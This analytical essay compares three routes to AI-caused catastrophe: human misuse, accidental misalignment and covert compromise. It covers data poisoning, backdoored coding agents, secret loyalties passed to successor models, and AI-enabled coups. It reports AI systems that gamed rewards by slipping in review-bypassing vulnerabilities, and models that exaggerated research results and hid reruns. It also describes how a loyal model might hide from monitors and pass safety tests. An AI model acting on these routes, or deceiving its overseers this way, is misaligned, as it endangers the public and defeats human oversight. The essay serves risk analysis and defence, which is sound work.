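# Hidden Backdoors and Compromised AI Systems as a Route to Catastrophe, Compared with Human Misuse

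## Three ways an AI system can cause a catastrophe

Advanced AI systems write software, analyse intelligence and handle paperwork across government and industry, so an attack or error that works through one of them can affect everyone who relies on it. Writers on AI risk have mostly discussed two ways this could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of critical systems or an illegitimate seizure of state power. The first is misuse, in which people direct a system to do harm. The second is accidental misalignment, in which a system comes out of training with harmful aims or behaviour that nobody intended. A third way, compromise, has had less attention. It occurs when someone covertly alters a system or takes it over, either with no right to do so or while hiding it from people entitled to know.

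In a hypothetical scenario, many government departments use the same coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision. Intruders then get into the country's payment systems and power grid through flaws in code that the agent wrote. Such wide use of AI in government is easy to imagine. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, cites figures showing that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and that the value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

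It could be misuse. A contractor with a valid login, paid by a hostile state, may have told the agent to leave the openings. In that case, the agent worked as its developers built it to, and the contractor was at fault.

Training could accidentally produce a system that creates a backdoor. Google DeepMind's plan for averting severe harm from artificial general intelligence, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes a coding system that is rewarded for how many of its changes go live. It learns to get changes deployed rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts where the human reviewers are unlikely to notice. As the developers grow confident in the system, they give it more permissions and watch it less. It then slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code with no review at all. Intruders can exploit this vulnerability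 like any other, even though no person intended it.

An AI system can also cause a catastrophe because someone has compromised it. Banerjee and Aarne open with a scenario set in late 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company and insert tainted material into the training of a leading coding agent. The agent then introduces subtle bugs only when it detects signs of an American software environment, and rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes. The company's researchers don't find out for nine months.

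The damage looks much the same in all three cases. But after misuse, an investigator would need to read the contractor's instructions; after an accident, the reward scheme; and after a compromise, the training data and access logs.

### What an attacker alters

An AI system is built around a model, whose behavior depends on its weights, the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Nobody writes these by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a multi-stage process that repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to examples. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of general text. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant or agent, partly through further examples and partly by rewarding outputs that the developers like.

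Pretraining and post-training are both open to data poisoning, the placing of material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Much pretraining text comes from the public internet, so an outsider can try to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne point out, however, that the developer's filters may remove the material, or it may not have the effect the attacker wanted. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, someone whose job gives them legitimate access to the developer's models, data or training systems. An attacker with enough access could instead replace the finished weights with a doctored set.

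An attacker may leave a backdoor in the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The input or situation that activates it is called the trigger. In the 2028 scenario, the trigger is any sign that the code belongs to an American organisation. A more ambitious attack gives the model a secret loyalty, an undisclosed and deliberately instilled disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor, which may be a person, company or state, is the model's principal.

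This kind of tampering is harder to spot than sabotage in ordinary software, where a reviewer can find the malicious line in the code. Poisoning becomes part of the model's learned behaviour, and Banerjee and Aarne expect it to leave no obvious traces in the finished system.

### Theft and tampering

The standard framework in information security sorts attacks by whether they breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that sensitive information stays secret, integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that people can use them when they need to. Banerjee and Aarne apply this triad to AI. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, planting a backdoor breaches integrity, and knocking out a data centre by flooding it with traffic breaches availability.

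Theft and tampering lead to different kinds of disaster, though both are commonly called "hacking an AI company". A thief who copies the weights has a capable system of his own. Further training can often remove the developer's safeguards, as Shah and colleagues note, and the thief can then use the model for any harm within its abilities. The resulting harm is misuse, because he knows how he changed his copy and nobody else depends on it. The developer's own model is unaffected. Someone who tampers with that model may steal nothing, but he endangers its legitimate users, who continue to trust it.

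Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is the most neglected part of the triad. Outages immediately cost companies money, so market pressure protects availability. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no equivalent for integrity.

They also separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's goals. Sabotage tends to show up in routine performance tests. The mildest subversion they consider is a general political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. But a backdoor can stay dormant through testing, and a capable model with a secret loyalty might adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery.

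### Where a hidden aim comes from and whom it serves

A developer can find it hard to tell a model that was tampered with from one that acquired its aim by accident. It helps to ask whether somebody put the aim there and whether it serves somebody in particular. Any combination of answers is possible, as the coding agent shows.

| | Loyalty to someone | Another aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Inserted** | An engineer at the developer tampers with post-training data so that the agent puts his interests above its users' | An extremist plants text in public sources so that the agent promotes an ideology |
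| **Accidental** | A badly designed reward leads the agent to favour the developer's chief executive, though nobody asked for this | The agent learns to get its code deployed by any means |

Most of the risk probably lies in inserted loyalties and in accidental aims that serve nobody. Few people with the access to insert an ideology into a model effectively hold one extreme enough to try, whereas ordinary self-interest is common among them. Loyalty is also easier to specify, because a loyal model can infer what the attacker wants as it goes along, or ask him, while an attacker who wants to instil his whole outlook has to know what it is and get it into the training data.

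Accidental loyalty is plausible because a model typically has information about who made it, and the text it trains on is full of people who are loyal to their employers. xAI's chatbot Grok, which looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, may be a mild case. No one conspires to create such a loyalty, so the executive who benefits may be as surprised as anyone, and may well report it.

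A simple backdoor does not fit the table well. An agent that writes a flaw whenever it meets a certain marker is useful to the attacker, but it can act almost by reflex, without having an aim or knowing whom it is helping.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) covers both reflexes of this kind and full-blown loyalties in one framework. It defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. In a short summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the research group Forethought also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. Under that definition, the accidental favourite in the table does not count, however much harm the agent does for him.

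The map has two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations that activate the loyalty. It ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker fixes in advance to the model itself assessing every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from a single action the attacker specified to anything the model judges useful.

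An agent that writes one particular flaw when it sees one particular marker is narrow in both activation and action. Security researchers have mostly studied this sort of backdoor. An agent that waits for a password from its principal and then does whatever it thinks the principal needs has narrow activation but wide action. An agent that constantly looks for chances to do one thing, such as steering contracts to the principal's company, has wide activation but narrow action. An agent that is wide on both dimensions resembles a human mole whose only standing instruction is to remember whose side he is on. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a follow-up to *AI Integrity*, treats agents that are wide on at least one dimension as the greatest concern, particularly models that could help a small group concentrate power or stage a coup.

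How much a basic backdoor differs from a sophisticated loyalty is an open question that affects how to interpret much of the later evidence. Banerjee and Aarne hold that the difference lies mainly in how capable the model is. The same poisoning that gives a weak model a crude bias might turn a stronger one into an agent that plans and conceals. If so, experiments with simple backdoors reveal a lot about the more serious threat. But teaching a model a goal that holds up in situations the attacker never foresaw looks harder than teaching it one response to a trigger, even though a capable model already knows who the world's governments are and roughly what they want. Banerjee and Aarne themselves doubt whether poisoned pretraining data is precise enough to instill such a goal.

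### Cases that blur the lines

Some backdoors only remove a model's safeguards. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could afterwards get past the model's guardrails. They count this as an attack on integrity, and it is compromise in the sense used here because someone covertly altered the model. But the model does not act on the attacker's behalf. Any harm depends on a user asking for it, and that user could do as much with any equally capable model that lacked safeguards. For judging how severe the harm could be, this case belongs with misuse.

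A leader who openly orders harm raises a different difficulty. A president who has lost an election might tell the army's AI systems, which are designed to obey him, to keep him in office. This is misuse, because nothing about the systems is hidden. In work on AI and coups summarised by the researcher Alfie Lamerton, Davidson and colleagues (2025) list AI workforces loyal to institutional leaders, hard-to-detect secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help in a coup as separate dangers. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer states openly, for instance in its published rules for a model.

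If the president secretly has the developer train the loyalty into the model, the same coup becomes a case of compromise. The developer's chief executive may have had the right to order changes to the company's models, but he hid this one from people entitled to know about it. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, so a secret change violates it even if the chief executive had the authority to make it.

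A misaligned AI could also tamper with its successor's training so that its accidental aim survives, much as a secretly loyal AI could pass on its loyalty. The original model would then be accidentally misaligned, while the new one would have been deliberately and covertly altered. Developers already use models to help build new ones, and Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents alongside states, insiders and terrorists as actors who might attack a model's integrity. It makes sense to count the whole episode as accidental when estimating how likely each route is, because no human intended any of it. For choosing defences, it is better to treat it as tampering, because secure training systems and careful records would hinder an AI saboteur as well as a human one. Shah and colleagues treat mixed cases similarly. For a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own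 weights, they would start by combining the defences against misuse and misalignment.

### Why rankings depend on the definitions

Several influential classifications have no separate category for compromise. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early survey by 26 researchers, treats it as a kind of malicious use. The survey covers any scenario in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or "compromises an AI system", to undermine someone else's security, and its examples include data poisoning.

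Shah and colleagues liken their category of misuse to that one. Their category covers users who ask, modify or deploy a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and they discuss the theft of weights under the same heading. But a poisoned model could also meet their definition of misalignment, which is harm that arises from something in the model or its training, including faulty training data, that the designers would not endorse. Both definitions refer to the developer's intent, so it is hard to say where Shah and colleagues would put an executive who corrupts his own company's model.

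The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its glossary defines tampering as secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour. A catastrophe that began this way could count as malicious use because of the attacker, or as a malfunction because of how the system failed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers only the two dangers in its title, and argues that many techniques for reducing misalignment plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A secretly loyal model fits both categories, because it is well aligned with its principal but badly misaligned with everyone else.

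Classifications that start from security tend to separate misusing AI from attacking it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes malicious use, in which people use AI to do harm, from malicious abuse, in which they exploit the AI system itself. The US Department of Homeland Security's guidelines for critical infrastructure distinguish attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation, according to *Security Snippets*, a bulletin from the law firm Hogan Lovells. These categories roughly match misuse, compromise and accident, but attacks on AI systems also include interrupting a service and extracting a model, neither of which has to alter the system. Dark Reading's *Feds: Reducing AI Risks Requires Visibility & Better Planning* reported that the Department of Energy went further and separated attacks on AI from compromise of the AI supply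 chain.

How these categories are defined can settle a comparison before any evidence is considered. If compromise counts as a kind of misuse, as it does for Brundage and colleagues, it cannot be more likely than misuse, because every case of compromise is also a case of misuse. If the two are separate categories, either could be more likely. If a survey covers only misuse and misalignment, each expert has to decide where a backdoored model belongs, so two experts who agree on all the facts may still give different estimates.

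## How a compromised AI could cause a catastrophe

For tampering with a model to cause a catastrophe, the altered behaviour has to survive the rest of training and testing, and the system has to be used where it can do great harm. The likelihood of this depends a good deal on where the attacker gains access, because the easiest places to reach tend to give the attacker the least control.

### Points of entry

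| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | What limits him |
|---|---|---|
| Public pretraining data | None inside the company; he publishes material that the developer may collect | He can't tell whether the developer will use it or what effect it will have |
| Private post-training data | Usually a job at the developer, or an employee's stolen login | Records of who changed the data may expose him |
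| The weights, edited directly | Permission to overwrite the stored model | Crude edits visibly damage performance |
| One model swapped for another | Control over which model the company puts into service | A comparison with the approved version reveals the swap |
| The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | Control over the product's settings | Anyone with access can read it, and it works only while it stays in place |
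| Text that a running agent reads | None inside the company; he plants instructions in a web page, email or file | The effect usually ends with the task |

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger. An insider has an advantage over someone posting on the public internet because he can see how the developer filters its data, and because the company probably vets its private data less strictly than data it collects from strangers. Some post-training data, such as users' ratings of answers, comes from outside the company, so a patient group could try to influence it without an insider.

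Direct edits to a model's weights seem less worrying. Setting some weights to zero or adding random noise makes the model perform worse. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs, so a sudden drop stands out.

An attacker could also swap the model for a version they trained elsewhere, which is more troubling. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suspects that the leading AI companies don't yet reliably prevent this. If he is right, such a swap, which involves no data poisoning, is the simplest way to get a secretly loyal model into wide use.

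An attacker can change a system prompt or plant text for an agent to read without changing the model's weights. In tests, researchers hijack agents with planted text often enough that it is a practical concern, but an attacker who wanted lasting control of many systems could use it only as a first step.

The need for access also limits who could carry out an attack. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, because they have money, hacking tools and a record of targeting industrial control systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely. Terrorists might be able to poison public data crudely, and ordinary criminals can make more money from ransomware. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, instead ranks executives of leading AI projects first among those who might give AI systems secret loyalties. These views conflict less than they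 seem to, because a foreign state already has reason to want flawed American software, while an executive gains most from a loyal model once AI can do the work of employees.

### A poisoned coding agent

Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario needs very little from the AI, which only has to write slightly worse code for certain customers.

Altering a coding agent appeals to the Chinese officers because it saves effort. For years they have spent billions finding flaws in software and planting new ones, one target at a time, and defenders often patch the flaws before anyone can use them. By 2028 a handful of coding agents write roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies, so altering one agent reaches thousands of organisations at once.

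When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, major technology companies were reporting that AI generated 25–30% of their new code. Adoption has grown quickly since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic is not a typical software firm, and banks and power companies will lag well behind it, but the scenario no longer depends on a dramatic change in how programmers work.

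The officers use stolen logins to get inside the AI company, but the poisoned code arrives through public repositories. After that, the altered agent has to stay within the normal error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an unaltered agent leaves an exploitable flaw in one of every 10,000 code changes. An altered agent that left flaws in two of every 10,000 would be hard to tell from an unaltered one with a temporarily high error rate. Over 100 million changes, it would add 10,000 extra flaws.

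The weakest step in the scenario is probably the next one, because the attackers don't know where the extra flaws are. They have to find them before the software's owners do, often without being able to read the code, and the owners have AI tools for the same job. An intelligence service that hunts for flaws professionally would do better at this than most attackers, but many of the 10,000 flaws would be in programs that nobody has any reason to attack.

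In the scenario, the officers succeed and gain full control of payment systems, military systems and industrial machinery. Whether this leads to catastrophe depends on how they use that control. A state at peace would usually prefer to spy quietly, because an open attack invites retaliation, so mass harm is most likely during a war or when one is close. Discovery of the compromise would also be very disruptive, because nobody could tell the poisoned code from the sound code. The government and industry would have to distrust every system updated in the previous nine months and rebuild years of software.

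### A loyalty that outlives the model

AI agents also write the software that trains new models, which opens a longer route. Davidson describes three attacks on the models that AI companies use in their own research:

- A secret loyalty without a password. The model works towards a hidden goal all the time and judges for itself when to act.
- A secret loyalty with a password. The model behaves normally until it meets the password, and then pursues the hidden goal.
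- A password that removes the safeguards. Whoever knows it has a model that will help with anything.

If the loyalty needs no password, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more after planting it. The company hands nearly all of its research to the loyal model, which tampers with the training of its successors so that they share the loyalty. They do the same to their own successors, until every system the company makes serves the attacker. By then the systems far surpass human experts, and they seize power for him.

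If the loyalty needs a password, someone has to bring it into the company's systems, which probably requires an insider. Davidson thinks AI agents might then pass the password to the agents they work with until most of them are acting on the loyalty.

If a password only removes a model's safeguards, the model will follow the attacker's instructions but won't pursue his goals on its own. He has to tell it to plant a loyalty in the next model, for example. Davidson finds this a lot less worrying than a model that is secretly loyal to the attacker, but suspects it may be much harder to defend against, partly because the same password could also give the attacker control of the models that are supposed to report misconduct.

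The typical attacker in Forethought's account is a chief executive who replaces his researchers with AI that openly obeys him, then orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Today he would need accomplices, because planting a loyalty in a prominent model takes a great deal of technical work, and Forethought thinks it would be very difficult to do unnoticed. An obedient AI workforce could do this work in secret without human accomplices.

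All three attacks depend on automated research, so Davidson expects them to become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. Before then, people still choose the training data and check the results, and a disloyal model is a threat only until the company retires it. Once AI takes over this work, the loyalty can pass to each new model without further effort from the attacker. Automation would probably also speed up progress, so the models that inherited the loyalty would be far more dangerous than the one the attacker tampered with.

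### How much AI research AI already does

Measured by the share of AI research and development it does, AI is quickly approaching Davidson's threshold. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, proposes ways to track how much of a company's research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, add that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

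The research also seems to be going faster. METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the findings: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The doubling is a rough estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

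Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace, where the doubling is plausibly due to AI. The company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

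None of this shows that AI could do the research alone. Owen and Bye (2026) tested that more directly for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and told them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They then compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how slowly Sol's ran. Fable's method brought no improvement. Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper came closer but still fell short, so implementing an idea seems to be a bottleneck as well as coming up with one. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research.

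Both models also exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance produce a better score, and Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns. Such exaggeration makes sabotage harder to spot, because a disloyal research agent that misreported its results would look much like an ordinary one.

On this evidence, AI has not reached the level of an expert researcher. A company can double its speed by having agents write code and run experiments while people supply the ideas. But the gap is narrowing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in research matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model post-training another with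 little instruction. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect to hand over the whole process between 2027 and 2028.

The early steps of the successor route may be possible sooner. Tampering with the next model requires access and a working method, but probably less originality than inventing a new way to train. Pistillo and colleagues find that agents already generate and filter pretraining data and supply the rewards in post-training. Very few people supervise this work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. An agent could therefore have a chance to corrupt a successor well before it could replace its own developers. Those developers still decide which research to pursue and which models to release, so a loyalty planted this early would have to survive their scrutiny for longer.

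Outsiders can't easily tell how far the automation of AI research has progressed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

### Military systems that pass their tests

*AI-Enabled Coups* illustrates how someone with a loyal model inside an AI company might gain control of an army. In its story, set in 2030, the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single project. The project's director, Nathan Reeves, replaces the human researchers with AI that answers to him and orders it to make every later system loyal to him too. No outside body has AI good enough to detect this loyalty. The military then receives drones, tanks and communications networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat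 robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Forethought expects armies to carefully vet the weapons they buy. But by the time procurement officers see a weapon, the AI systems that helped design it may have been disloyal for several generations, and may have worked hard to get it through its safety tests. If one company is far ahead of the rest, it may be the only organization with enough expertise to vet its product.

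A coup today depends on soldiers who are willing to take part, and in established democracies they rarely are. Robots that replace soldiers would remove this check. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

An attacker could instead wait until the machines are in service and then hack them, but would have to reach a great many at once. Forethought thinks this could happen if a small group had far better hacking tools than anyone else and most of the machines shared the same weaknesses because one company's AI had designed them.

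In one of Forethought's scenarios, which doesn't require robots, officers planning a coup hack the AI adviser that most military personnel use. They use it to tell everyone at the same moment that the takeover has broad support and has already succeeded. This is plausible because coups often succeed by looking inevitable. This is the military scenario closest to present technology, but it may also be the easiest to defeat, because officers who doubt the message can call one another.

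A simpler backdoor could still cause a military to lose a battle. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a particular marker and then refuses to engage the target. An enemy state would value such a backdoor highly, but the backdoor wouldn't give anyone control of a government.

The full route to a coup would require much more advanced technology than exists today. Forethought says that current military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough, and its analysis assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. The most doubtful assumption may be the political one, that a democracy would field large numbers of fully autonomous weapons whose design came mainly from one company. Forethought responds that governments cut corners when they fear losing a war, and that warnings about coups are easy to dismiss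 as speculation while a rival is arming.

### What a secret loyalty needs in order to work

Banerjee has since set out three conditions that must all hold at once for a secretly loyal AI to cause a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to instil the intended loyalty, the AI must be able to hide it, and the AI must have the ability and the access to act on it.

To be loyal in the right way, a model has to understand what its principal wants. Banerjee thinks models can already do this or soon will. Training also has to produce the intended loyalty rather than a similar one. Suppose North Korea's leader wants a chatbot that slants its answers only when the subject is Korea. Training might instead make it favor authoritarian governments in general, which users would notice. In one well-known experiment, training had a similarly unintended effect when models trained on examples of insecure code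 began to endorse violence and human enslavement. Banerjee still sees little evidence that this problem will stop attackers, because recent experiments have planted loyalties that stayed within their intended bounds.

Those loyalties were modest, however. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a model that favoured a chosen politician only under one specific condition. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that subtly favouring someone is quite different from planning and weighing consequences on their behalf.

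Banerjee is least certain about whether a compromised AI could stay hidden. Human spies can think in silence and meet their handlers in private, but many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can read this reasoning and can also deny the model private notes and unmonitored messages. Banerjee expects the developers' advantage to shrink as models become more capable, and doubts that any monitoring would contain a superintelligent one. Scale still adds to the attacker's risk of exposure, because a human mole has one cover story to maintain, while a popular model holds millions of conversations, and a single revealing one could expose every copy.

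Banerjee names three capabilities, any one of which he thinks would give a compromised AI enough ability and access to cause a catastrophe. Automated AI research worries him most, because he expects it soonest. He calls superhuman persuasion fairly speculative, and thinks AI control of robots and other physical systems may take a long time to arrive. He also expects attackers to wait for automated research before trying to plant a hidden loyalty, because doing it well will probably be too hard for one person without AI help. But an AI that can plant loyalties can presumably also look for them, so automated research could help the developer too, provided it has an AI it can trust.

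Even a well-planted loyalty may not last. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who interferes nine months into a year-long training run. The remaining three months of ordinary training may erase what he planted. To be safe, he would also have to make the model resist changes to its loyalty, which adds another step that could fail or that the developer could notice. He also can't count on any stage of training being the last, since companies keep updating models after release.

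For the coding agent, this means that a new version might lose the backdoor, and the attackers would have to start again. On the successor route, the loyalty has to survive every handover. If each handover had a 90% chance of preserving it intact, it would survive five of them only 59% of the time. Nobody knows the real odds, and a capable model might improve them by checking its own work. But a slightly changed loyalty could be worse for the attacker than one that disappeared, because he would have accidentally created powerful misaligned systems that served something close to his interests but not the same.

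### Demonstrated and conjectural links

The coding-agent route is the best supported. Researchers have planted backdoors through poisoned data, including ones that make a model write insecure code, and programmers already rely heavily on a few agents. It is still conjecture that an attacker could get such a backdoor into a leading commercial agent, keep the flaws it inserts rare enough to go unnoticed for months, and then find enough of them to bring down critical systems.

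Researchers have separately demonstrated several parts of the successor route. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which hidden behaviour persisted through safety training, and others in which traits passed from model to model through training data even after the data was filtered. AI agents also help train real successors. The agenda leaves open whether anyone can build a broader loyalty, in which a model decides for itself when or how to help its principal. A model that passes on such a loyalty of its own accord, through a company's actual training runs and over several generations, is still hypothetical.

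The military route is subject to all of the same uncertainty. In addition, no country has an army of autonomous machines large enough to seize power, so nobody can yet test whether a hidden loyalty would get through the procurement checks for one. Parts of this route do have precedents, since hackers break into military networks and small forces have overthrown governments.

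## Arguments about which route is likelier

Even if every step of a compromise is feasible, an attacker may have an easier option, because he can often use an AI system for harm without altering it. The likelihood of compromise therefore depends partly on how attackers weigh it against misuse. Accidental misalignment needs a separate comparison because nobody chooses it.

### What an attacker gains by tampering

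The main advantage of compromising a model, rather than misusing one, is access to systems the attacker couldn't otherwise reach. A foreign intelligence service can use a commercial model to look for flaws in American software, but it can't log in to a classified American network, where a model it had altered might already be running. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support targeting in military operations and automate scientific work in national laboratories.

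An attacker who alters a model can also have thousands of copies act within the same hour, because every copy carries the same alteration, whereas a human spy works in one office. Someone who misuses a model can run many copies too, but he has to pay for them, and they start outside the systems he wants to damage.

Deniability appeals most to states. A flaw left by an altered coding agent looks like an ordinary mistake, and investigators who find the tampering still have to work out who was behind it. Banerjee and Aarne think fear of attribution restrains governments, since a state caught attacking American companies damages its diplomatic relations and risks retaliation.

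A secret loyalty is harder to deny than a simple backdoor because the model's behaviour eventually favours someone. An executive might claim that the model became loyal to him by accident, and investigators might believe him if accidental loyalties turn out to be common. He would have more trouble explaining a loyalty that also seemed designed to escape detection.

### What tampering costs

The training needed to insert a backdoor may be cheap. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a 2025 essay, estimates that reproducing a simple backdoor from one well-known experiment would cost about $30 at commercial prices. A sophisticated secret loyalty that took 100 times as much training would cost about $3,000.

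The main difficulty is getting a company to use the altered model. An engineer can freely alter a private copy, but must then replace the main model with it or persuade colleagues to adopt it. The essay rates both steps as difficult and likely to get the engineer caught. Davidson, however, suspects that the leading companies don't reliably prevent such swaps. An outsider who breaks in may use up hacking tools needed for other targets. Even states have a limited supply of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and may not want to use them up this way.

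An attacker who poisons a model's training data also faces uncertainty. He may wait months for the model's release, whereas someone who misuses an existing model finds out at once whether it has helped him. He also can't be sure that the change survived unless he tests it, and a test on the public product could leave a record with the developer.

An attacker who acts too early wastes the effort. According to the same essay, giving a secret loyalty to Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, would have gained an attacker nothing valuable, because the model wasn't capable enough to make use of it. In the essay's example, a model built in 2030 can't pass a loyalty on to its successor, one built in 2031 barely can, and one built in 2032 does so easily. An attacker who starts in 2030 has to repeat the work in 2031 and risks exposure both times. The 2031 model would probably need a lot of time and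 computing power to find a reliable way to pass the loyalty on, which could also expose the attacker. The attacker does best to wait for a model like the 2032 one. If attackers reason this way, even a complete absence of secret loyalties today would be weak evidence that there will be none in the next decade.

Most criminals have little reason to compromise an AI system, because simpler crimes pay better. Banerjee and Aarne consider a scheme in which someone biases a model that investment funds rely on, buys the shares it will favour and profits when the price rises. The scheme would work only if the funds acted on the model's advice at the right moment, and regulators watch for unusual trading.

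### Why misuse is open to more people

Misuse faces few of these obstacles. It takes an account with an AI company or a copy of an open model, whose weights anyone can download. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) concludes that nobody can practically prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI. Guardrails work modestly well on models that a company runs on its own computers, but users can run open models wherever they like and retrain them fairly cheaply. Rescorla puts the best Chinese models, which are open, roughly six months to a year behind the leading American ones. If that gap persists, keeping a dangerous ability behind guardrails mostly just delays access to it by about a year.

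Most people who could misuse a capable model still couldn't cause a catastrophe with it. Even with its help, they would have to build and deliver the weapon they designed, or break into the systems they wanted to hack. How much AI shortens these steps is not well understood. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI's current abilities could lead to a catastrophe. That gap affects estimates of misuse as well as of more exotic dangers.

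Far more people could misuse an AI system than could compromise a leading model, but the typical misuser is weak. Those who could compromise a leading model are mostly states and insiders, who are dangerous even without a backdoor.

### Leaders who need no backdoor

Some of the people best placed to cause a catastrophe already control powerful AI systems and may not need to conceal that control. Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI that serves one leader or a small group, whether or not that loyalty is secret. In one of its examples, a country under threat buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that helps him stay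 in power, even though no one has tampered with them.

A leader can want such robots without plotting anything, because obedient systems are useful for ordinary purposes. He also has real authority, which makes it hard to write a rule that stops a coup without interfering with legitimate orders. During a constitutional crisis, a robot might have to judge which side is acting legally, perhaps based on false information from one of them. Forethought also expects new systems to receive less scrutiny during a war or a pandemic, when governments are in a hurry.

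A leader could instead gain power by keeping the best AI to himself, which Forethought calls exclusive access. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. This delay would matter much more if research sped up. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a company with a four-month lead would be as far ahead of its rivals as the first ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

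An executive who had replaced his researchers with AI might be one of very few people able to use the company's best system. He could ask it to plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in the constitution or design weapons. The system would only have to follow his instructions and would not need a hidden aim.

A leader needs secretly loyal AI mainly when he has no authority over the systems he wants to control. A president commands the army and can openly ask for robots that obey him, but an AI executive would have to keep any military robots' loyalty to him secret. Secrecy could also help a president if courts or officials would block an open request. But Forethought imagines a popular president who openly demands loyal AI throughout the government and gets it despite resignations and an outcry in the press.

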